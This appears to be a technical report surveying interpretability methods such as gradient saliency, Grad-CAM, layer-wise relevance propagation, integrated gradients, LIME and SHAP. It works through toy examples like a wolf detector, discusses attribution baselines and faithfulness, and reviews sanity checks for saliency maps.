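# Interpretability methods for neural networks outside reinforcement learning, and how far each explains what was learned

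## What counts as explaining a network's decision?

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a neural network gets from its input to its output. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises an AI system's computations in human-understandable terms. This definition is wide and leaves open how good the characterisation has to be. Researchers need such methods because nobody writes a network's internal numbers directly. Engineers choose a design and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of these numbers until the outputs are good. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result.

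A high test score does not show that a network has learned an adequate solution. Räuker and colleagues point out that test sets typically miss part of what a system meets in use. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and others that relied more on an elephant's hide than on its shape. Such a fish classifier will do well on a test set full of anglers' photographs but badly on fish in the sea.

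This report covers methods that researchers use on image classifiers and language models. Agents that learn by trial and error raise further questions about goals and plans over time, though today's language models also learn partly this way, and researchers apply the same methods to them.

### Layers, weights and gradients

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, introduces the subject with colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The simplest classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying each number by a weight, summing the results and adding a constant. Each class has its own set of weights.

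Lecture slides by Batra work this through for a picture of only four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The weights for "dog" give 437.9, well above the scores for "cat" and "ship", and the classifier's answer is therefore "dog".

A deep network stacks many such steps. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and then applies a simple function, often max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and a neuron is a unit that produces one of them. The max(0, x) step makes the effect of one pixel depend on the rest of the picture. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum like the one above, and the weights would largely explain the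 decision. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, describe the usual image classifier as a feature extractor, which performs most of these layered computations, followed by a classifier head that turns the features into an answer.

A final function, the softmax, converts class scores into probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the probability of class c as P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), where S_c is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes. A class's probability can therefore change while its score stays the same. Suppose three classes score 2, 1 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 0.67. If the other two scores each fall by 1, the first class's probability rises to 0.84. Simonyan and colleagues worked with scores for this reason, and any answer to "why wolf?"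 has to specify whether it explains the score or the probability.

Many methods rely on gradients, which measure how fast one quantity changes as another changes slightly. In the four-pixel classifier, the gradient of the cat score with respect to the second pixel is −0.5, so raising that pixel by one unit lowers the score by half a unit, whatever the other pixels are. In a deep network, the gradient differs from picture to picture. Simonyan and colleagues use a straight-line approximation of the score near a given image I, S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w lists the gradients for all the pixels. Pixels with large entries in w need to change least to move the score most. Räuker and colleagues caution that such explanations are only as valid as the local approximation. Training also uses gradients, but takes them with respect to the weights and adjusts each weight to reduce error. To explain a trained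 network, researchers hold the weights fixed and vary the input or the activations.

### How a language model predicts the next token

A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, a first step called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its value after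 layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

Here h_0 is the embedding. Attn_k is the output of layer k's attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP_k is the output of a block of ordinary neurons (a multilayer perceptron) that works on each token separately. The unembedding then turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

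Elhage and colleagues show what the parts of a transformer contribute by starting with one that has no layers, only the embedding and unembedding. This model has access only to the current token, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as giving "Obama" a high score after "Barack". Predictions that depend on earlier tokens need attention heads to carry that information forward.

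Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract one head's contribution and see what happens to the prediction. This makes transformers convenient to take apart, but they are still complex. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96 layers, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that any component's output can influence any later component. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) covers billions of candidate connections.

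### From correlation to mechanism

An explanation of why a chatbot refuses some requests can be modest or ambitious. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* to show which claims different kinds of evidence support.

The weakest claim is that a property is associated with an activation. Researchers record a layer's activations on many prompts, note which prompts the model refused, and check whether the activations predict the refusals. If p(y | h) differs from p(y), where y is refusal and h is the activations, refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal or that later layers use the information. For example, an earlier layer might respond to violent vocabulary and both alter these activations and trigger the refusal by another route.

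Neuroscientists encountered this gap first. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which an object's category can be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise it. The paper draws a parallel with networks that encode linguistic properties their task never required. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compares the danger of misreading such patterns to the "dead salmon effect", named after a brain scan of a dead fish that showed apparent activity because the analysis tested thousands of locations without correcting for chance.

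A stronger claim is that a part of the network causes an output, and researchers have to intervene to test it. They replace the part's activations h with another value h̃, run the rest of the network, and compare how often the model refuses, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with how often it refused before. A difference shows that the part affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that it is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect would survive a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the refusal).

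The size of such an effect can also overstate or understate what a component normally does. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shock that sudden silencing gives to downstream circuits. When researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components partly compensate, more on some inputs than on others, so the measured drop may understate the head's normal role.

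The strongest claim is that a mechanism accounts for the behaviour. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations, units and transformations that together produce a behaviour, and researchers often describe one as a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections. To support this claim, researchers need to know what each part does and how the parts depend on one another, as well as that each part matters. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that shows the extra work involved. Before a movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area hold a pattern that predicts it. Briefly silencing one half disrupted the pattern, which then quickly recovered. When experimenters silenced both halves, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The comparison suggested that the halves are partly redundant and that either can restore the other,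 which silencing one side alone could not have established.

A mechanism can also be real but incomplete. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance, a rule of thumb for which they cite no particular study, and that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. Joshi and colleagues object to the phrase "the circuit". They argue that an intervention may show that some set of parts is enough to shift an output, but the phrase implies that no other set would be enough and that the behaviour would fail without this one.

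Researchers often word their findings more strongly than the evidence allows, or at least leave room for a stronger reading. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues labelled 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one ranks verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely by convention. The team attributes the problem more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

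*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) sets prediction, rather than causal evidence, as the standard. On this view, a pattern in the activations is useful if it forecasts what a model will do on new inputs, much as geneticists learn from the correlation between red hair and painkiller tolerance without isolating every step between them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of inputs carries over only if the evidence has ruled out rival explanations that fit those inputs equally well and fail elsewhere. That seems right as a warning about untested conditions, but it is no reason to discard a correlation that has already passed tests on fresh and different data. Sharkey and colleagues take a position between these two, in which understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary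 inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can persuade people and still be wrong about the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. To show the harm in confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

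A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its "reasons". It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer.

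On their view, researchers should therefore not ask people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Comparing explanations with the reasons a human expert would give has the same flaw. If a network uses fingers to identify fish, its explanation should mention fingers, even though an expert's would not.

That leaves only indirect tests, which rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg find that some existing tests assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently counts as unfaithful. But Barez and colleagues hold that models with identical outputs may carry out radically different computations, in which case both explanations could be correct. Other tests assume that similar inputs with similar outputs involve similar reasoning,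 or that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results of such tests can vary across tasks and models, and treats how to validate faithfulness as an open problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading how faithful a method is, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, instead of judging it faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the network loses information, so a long enough search will find an input on which the two disagree.

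### One decision or behaviour in general

An explanation's scope is separate from its strength. Wan and colleagues contrast a doctor who wants to know why a model gave a particular diagnosis for one patient's X-ray with a zoologist who wants to know which features the model associates with a bird species. The doctor needs a local explanation, while the zoologist needs one that holds across a class. A global explanation is broader still and covers the decision rules of the entire model. Simonyan and colleagues produced both of the narrower kinds for one network by mapping the pixels that mattered in a single photograph and generating an image of what the network associates with a class.

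Claims about average effects and claims about single outputs do not imply each other without further assumptions. Suppose that disabling some component lowers a chatbot's refusal rate from 90% to 60% over a thousand prompts. The average does not show whether the component mattered for any particular prompt, and on a few it might have worked against refusal. A researcher may also find a change to the activations that would have made the model refuse one jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues accept that as a claim about that single run, but require further assumptions about the network's structure before anyone extends it to other prompts.

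### A toy wolf detector

For a real network, nobody has the complete answer with which to compare an explanation. A made-up one can supply it. The wolf detector has two inputs: s, the amount of snow in a picture, from 0 to 2, and c, which is 1 if the animal wears a collar and 0 if it does not. It has two hidden units,

h1 = max(0, 1 − s) and h2 = c,

and its output, the wolf score, is

y = 1 − h1,

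with zero weight on h2. For a picture with s = 2 and c = 1, h1 is 0, h2 is 1 and y = 1. The true mechanism is known, so each method can be checked against it.

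## Which parts of the input did the decision depend on?

An attribution gives each input a score for its part in one output, and a saliency map shows these scores as a heat map over the pixels or words. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. In the wolf detector, the output y rises with s until s reaches 1, and then stays at 1. For the picture with s = 2 and c = 1, slightly more or less snow changes nothing, so the gradient is 0 and snow gets no credit. But removing the snow from the picture lowers y from 1 to 0, and because nothing else affects y, one would expect snow to get all the credit.

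Both numbers are correct. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the picture, while removal measures how much of the output depended on the snow. Anyone who mistakes the gradient for the effect of removal will wrongly conclude that the detector ignores snow.

The two can differ even in a network with no flat regions. In the four-pixel cat classifier, the fourth pixel has the largest weight, 2.0, so the score is most sensitive to it. But its value is only 2, so it adds 4 to the score. The second pixel has a weight of −0.5 and a value of 231, so it subtracts 115.5.

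### Gradients, plain and smoothed

For the pixel in row i and column j, Simonyan and colleagues compute

M_ij = max over k of |∂S_c / ∂I_ijk|,

where S_c is the score for class c and k runs over the pixel's three colour values. A bright spot on the map marks a pixel where a tiny change in at least one colour would move the score a lot, up or down. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

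The team used these maps in a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects. Their network had been trained only on class labels, not object positions. With five guesses per picture, its error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had more supervision. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are, but this result doesn't show that they mark what the decision depended on, which may not be the object.

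Gradient maps also look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved in small steps from one photograph to a copy that people could not tell apart from it. The network classified every step correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel swung widely along the way. If the gradient at one exact point is partly an accident, an average over nearby points should be more informative:

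M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise_i).

The method adds random noise to copies of the picture, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of about 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and that the maps changed little after 50 copies.

They judged the results by eye, on 200 pictures, and found the smoothed maps more coherent, which is evidence that the maps look plausible. They also acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide real information about it. Smoothing also doesn't solve the problem with the wolf detector. With noise at 20% of the snow range, s drops below 1 in fewer than one sample in a hundred, so the average gradient for snow is about 0.006.

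Even the choice of colours affects what a viewer concludes. Smilkov and colleagues cap the brightest 1% of values, because otherwise a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black. Taking absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs but hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

### Grad-CAM

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations, a feature map, that records where in the picture it responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last layer of these maps, on the reasoning that its neurons respond to things like object parts while still keeping track of position. They first give each feature map A^k a weight for class c, which is the average gradient of the class score over the map's Z positions:

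α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c / ∂A^k_ij.

They then add up the maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero:

L = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k).

A region is highlighted if filters that raise the class score responded there. In the networks used, the resulting map is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which is stretched to cover the picture.

Grad-CAM located objects somewhat better than plain gradients on the same network, with a single-guess error of 56.5% against 61.1%. It also separates classes well. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, its "cat" map covers only the cat, while guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back, gave nearly identical maps for both animals. But the Grad-CAM map is too coarse to show why the network answered "tiger cat" in particular. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiply it by the guided backpropagation map, which brings out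 the cat's stripes.

### Dividing up the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back through the network until every pixel has a share. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the shares in each layer to add up to the same total, the score itself. Their example of a rule that does this is

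R_(i←k) = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk.

Here R_k is the relevance of neuron k, a_i is the activation of a neuron i that feeds into it, and w_ik is the weight between them. The rule divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, the contributions sum to 2, so the inputs get relevances of 9 and −3.

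The rule fails when the contributions sum to zero. A common repair, used for some layers in the tissue-image study *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, is to add a small number ε, with the same sign as the sum, to the denominator. This doesn't help in the wolf detector. At s = 2 the first hidden unit is 0 and the second has zero weight, so the rule gives 0/0. With a positive ε the division works, but snow gets a score of 0. Treating the constant in y = 1 − h1 as another contributor doesn't help either, because the constant then gets the whole score. Snow switched off a unit that would have subtracted from the constant, and a rule that only follows active units misses this.

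To give snow credit for that, a method needs a comparison with a picture without snow. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

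In words, an input's share is the distance it moved from the baseline multiplied by the average gradient along the route.

For the wolf detector, the baseline can be (0, 0), a picture with no snow and no collar. On the way from there to (2, 1), the gradient for snow is 1 during the first half and 0 during the second, so it averages 0.5. Snow changes by 2, so its share is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The gradient for the collar is always 0, so its share is 0. The shares add up to 1, the difference in output between the picture and the baseline.

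In practice, a program adds up gradients at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points, and they recommend checking that the shares add up to the change in output. They used the method on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. It mostly picked out sensible phrases, such as "how many" for a number, but also the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms got identical shares despite having different neighbours, which they traced to a flaw in the network's design.

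### Removing parts of the input

The direct way to find out whether something mattered is to take it away. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a picture and recorded the output at each position. The importance of a patch is then

f(x) − f(x with the patch covered).

One picture showed a Pomeranian with a ball. Covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, a strong response inside the network was a poor guide to what the answer depended on. The strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel.

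Covering one part of the input at a time fails when either of two parts would be enough to produce the output. Suppose a detector computes y = min(1, snow + trees), and a picture has one unit of each. Removing either one leaves y at 1, so occlusion scores both as irrelevant, even though removing both lowers y to 0.

LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes many combinations of parts. It divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of them, and records the network's output each time. It then fits a simple weighted sum g to these outputs by minimising

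Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here z is an altered picture, z′ lists which patches it keeps, and π(z) gives more weight to pictures closer to the original. Ω limits how many patches the explanation may use. The weight of a patch in g is its attribution, roughly how much its presence adds to the output. If (0, 0) is the picture with everything removed, g fits the wolf detector perfectly with a weight of 1 for snow and 0 for the collar.

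The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits. First, if the network's behaviour is far from a weighted sum even on inputs close to the picture, no such g will be faithful, though the size of the fitting error gives some warning. Second, patches may be the wrong units, since no set of patches explains why a network labels sepia photographs "retro".

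Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in set S are present, out of M inputs in all. The share of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

summed over all sets S that leave out i. The formula amounts to adding the inputs one at a time in random order and averaging how much the output changes when i arrives. With snow and trees, whichever comes first raises y from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. In the wolf detector, snow adds 1 in either order and gets the full 1.

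An exact calculation for 20 patches requires over a million sets of patches. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named this use of Shapley values SHAP and proposed several ways to approximate them. One uses the same kind of fit as LIME but weights the samples differently. With ten patches, a sample that keeps just one patch, or all but one, counts 70 times as much as a sample that keeps five. Lundberg and Lee prove that these weights lead to the Shapley values, whereas LIME's weights, chosen by rule of thumb, generally don't.

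### What the axioms settle

With no known right answer to check against, Sundararajan and colleagues found that their empirical tests could not separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or from the effects of unnatural test pictures. They turned to axioms instead, conditions that any reasonable attribution should meet:

- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline.
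- **Sensitivity:** if the input and baseline differ in one place only and the outputs differ, that place gets a nonzero share. A companion condition gives zero to any input that the function does not depend on.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in both the picture and the baseline, get equal shares.
- **Linearity:** for a weighted sum of two networks, the shares are the same weighted sum of each network's shares.
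- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the wolf detector shows. Completeness alone is a weak condition, since a method that always gave the entire difference to the top-left pixel would satisfy it. Together, the conditions are much stricter. Among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients, which uses a straight line, always satisfies symmetry. Lundberg and Lee similarly show that, once the meaning of "absent" is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three conditions. One is consistency, which requires that an input's share not fall if the network changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

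These two uniqueness results are for different methods. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function on which the methods disagree, min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). For example, x1 could be flour and x2 yeast, with enough flour for one loaf and enough yeast for three. Integrated gradients attributes the whole loaf to flour, because flour is the scarcer ingredient all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values attribute half to each ingredient, because neither makes bread without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method over the other is somewhat subjective.

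Implementation invariance deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Layer-wise relevance propagation violates it, and so does DeepLIFT, a related method that passes back differences from a reference input. Take two networks that compute

max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2)) and max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2)).

The two networks always give the same output. For the input (3, 1) and reference (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 on the first network but 2 and −1 on the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 on both. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for attributions to depend on accidents of training, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe the function from input to output. But a method that satisfies their axiom gives the same attributions for any two networks whose outputs always agree, so it cannot reveal which of two mechanisms a network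 uses to produce those outputs.

### The choice of baseline

The axioms apply to a given baseline and don't determine which one to choose. A two-pixel classifier shows how much the attributions depend on this choice. It detects a dark ball on a light background with the score y = w − b, where w is the brightness of the background pixel and b that of the ball pixel, both from 0 to 1. For a black ball on white, b = 0, w = 1 and y = 1. Integrated gradients gives the following shares.

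| Baseline | Score at baseline | Share of ball pixel | Share of background pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (both 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (both 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (both 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row uses the same classifier, picture and method but a different baseline, and the shares always add up to 1. Shapley values computed with these baselines match the shares in each row because the classifier is a weighted sum. With a black baseline, the ball's share is 0 because the ball is already black. Each row shows a different comparison, such as this picture against a black one, so readers need to know the baseline to tell which comparison a heat map shows.

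Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, and they suggest a black image for object recognition. All three baselines in the table score zero, and each arguably contains no signal. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example of the same problem. If the baseline for blood sugar is 0, a patient's reading of 0 gets no attribution, although that level would be fatal.

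The article discusses alternative baselines for images. Blurring the picture is an intuitive way to remove detail, but it gives more attribution to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise avoids blindness to one fixed colour, but some noise pixels will happen to match the picture. Averaging over many random baselines reduces the effect of these chance matches, but someone has to choose the distribution to draw them from. For tabular data, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) considers a baseline of average values. With this baseline, a person of average height gets zero attribution for height, however much the model uses it.

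### Inputs that go together

Computing Shapley values requires a way to fill in missing inputs. Besides a fixed baseline, there are two common choices. The marginal version uses values from random training examples, while the conditional version uses values that fit the inputs still present. The two versions agree if the inputs are independent of each other, but inputs in real data seldom are.

Suppose half of the wolf detector's training pictures show an animal in snow without a collar (s = 2, c = 0) and the other half show an animal with a collar and no snow (s = 0, c = 1). The average output is 0.5. For a picture of the first kind the output is 1, so the difference to divide between snow and collar is 0.5. In the conditional version, the absence of a collar implies that there is snow, so it is enough on its own to raise the expected output to 1. Snow and collar each get 0.25, although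 the detector gives the collar zero weight. The marginal version gives snow 0.5 and the collar 0, but it runs the detector on animals with both a collar and snow and on animals with neither, combinations that never appeared in training.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), a model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten inputs, but the conditional method still gave those seven nonzero shares. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden attribute could therefore get a false alarm. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows a different problem with the marginal method. When inputs are correlated, this method tests the model in regions with little or no training data, where the output may be arbitrary.

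*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the purpose. *InstaSHAP* (2025) favours the conditional version because the others overemphasise the model's algebra compared with the statistics of the data. But the algebra is what matters for finding out what a network relies on, so the marginal version seems better for that purpose, as long as the artificial inputs aren't too strange. Someone who reports using "SHAP" may have used either version, since Lundberg and Lee define it conditionally but then offer approximations that treat the inputs as independent. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard, but that form requires an estimate of how the inputs depend on one another, and errors in the estimate end up in the explanation.

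With this many free choices, methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to publish each heat map with the choices behind it, including the baseline and how missing inputs were treated.

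### Attention weights

A transformer's attention weights alone don't show how much each token contributed to an attention head's output, because the tokens' values matter too. For each token, the head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the tokens it draws on, then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. A weight of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean "90% of the reason". If one token has weight 0.9 and value 0, and another has weight 0.1 and value 5, the whole output of 0.5 comes from the second. If both values are 5, the output is 5 whatever the weights are.

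In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention weights as explanations. In the text classifiers they studied, attention weights often had little correlation with gradient-based importance, and they could find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input, while a network learns to produce its attention weights jointly with the rest of the model. When they trained whole models to have different attention, the resulting weights guided a simpler classifier less well than the originals did. They also argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether "explanation" means a plausible account or the only faithful one.

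After this exchange, attention weights are still evidence of where a head draws information from, but they don't measure how much each token contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted that information can take other routes through a network. The residual stream is one such route in a transformer. After the first layer, each token's vector also already contains information from other tokens.

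### Practice with current transformers

Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches and treat them as tokens. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attribution methods for these models into three families. The first uses signals inside the network. For example, attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final layer. Newer versions add gradients or rules from relevance propagation, and LeGrad uses the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights. These methods are fast, but they are often specific to one architecture and can miss information that travels outside attention.

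The second family of methods removes patches. A transformer can accept a shorter list of tokens, so a method called TIS leaves some patches out instead of painting them grey, which avoids choosing a fill-in colour. Removal measures an actual effect on the output, but it requires many runs per picture and produces maps as coarse as the patches.

Methods in the third family train a second network to produce the map in one pass. Schinagl and colleagues train theirs to rank pixels so that deleting the top ones quickly lowers the class probability and inserting them quickly raises it. They report sharper maps and better scores than earlier methods. These deletion and insertion scores are also commonly used to grade attributions, so good scores are weaker evidence for this method than for one that wasn't trained on them.

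For a language model, the calculation divides the score of one output token among the tokens before it. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a translation system, using a baseline of zeros for every word's vector. The score for the German "und" came mostly from "and", and the score for "Morgen" came mostly from "morning". A chatbot's answer is harder to handle because 300 tokens need 300 separate attributions, and the later ones spread credit over the chatbot's own earlier words as well as the user's question. Barez and colleagues devote about one page to input attribution in a survey of well over a hundred pages, partly because their subject is internal mechanisms. Much of the language-model research they cover applies similar gradient and removal calculations to parts inside the network.

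## Do saliency maps reflect what the network learned?

Researchers have no correct map to check a saliency map against, but they can test a weaker requirement. If a map explains what a network learned, it should change when they erase what the network learned.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two tests to check whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map after each step (17 steps for Inception v3, their largest network). In the other, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "coat", and trained a new network on them. These networks memorised the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but did no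 better than guessing on new ones, so they had learned nothing true about the classes for a map to reveal.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers the team randomised. The guided backpropagation maps changed after label shuffling, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

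For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The team ranked the pixels by score in the maps from before and after randomization and measured how well the rankings agreed. With signs kept, agreement fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, which many heat maps use, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomization. Integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so shapes in the image appear in the map even when the gradient is noise.

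Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a filter that outlines sharp boundaries without using a network. Its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. Someone who expects a network to rely on the bird in an image will readily accept an outline of the bird as an explanation of the network's output.

### What a failed check shows

A map may also stay the same because the picture contains little else to highlight. A handwritten digit sits alone on an empty background, so maps from a trained network and a random network could both reasonably highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which only part of the picture determines the label. In one task, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso's group. A network fine-tuned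 on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps from both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso, while the maps from a random network covered both halves.

The evidence is only example maps, without a score, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failed check applies to a particular combination of method, network and task rather than to the method in general. Yona and Greenfeld still accept the principle behind the check, but argue that when done carefully, it is so easy to pass that it can't distinguish one method from another.

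Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization check to rank methods. A method that produced new random noise each time would get an excellent score, because its maps before and after scrambling would have nothing in common. The same effect raises the scores of noisy gradient maps.

Scrambling the top layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the output can't depend on the lake whatever the weights above them are, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after scrambling. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its class scores remained correlated with the originals. Other tests blur the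 regions a map marks and measure the effect on the output. On these, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the scrambling tests.

Binder and colleagues would keep the check only to test whether scrambling the network's weights changes a map at all. That seems right. Their point about intact lower layers no longer applies once every layer is random, but Yona and Greenfeld's point about the picture still does.

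### Removing what the map marks

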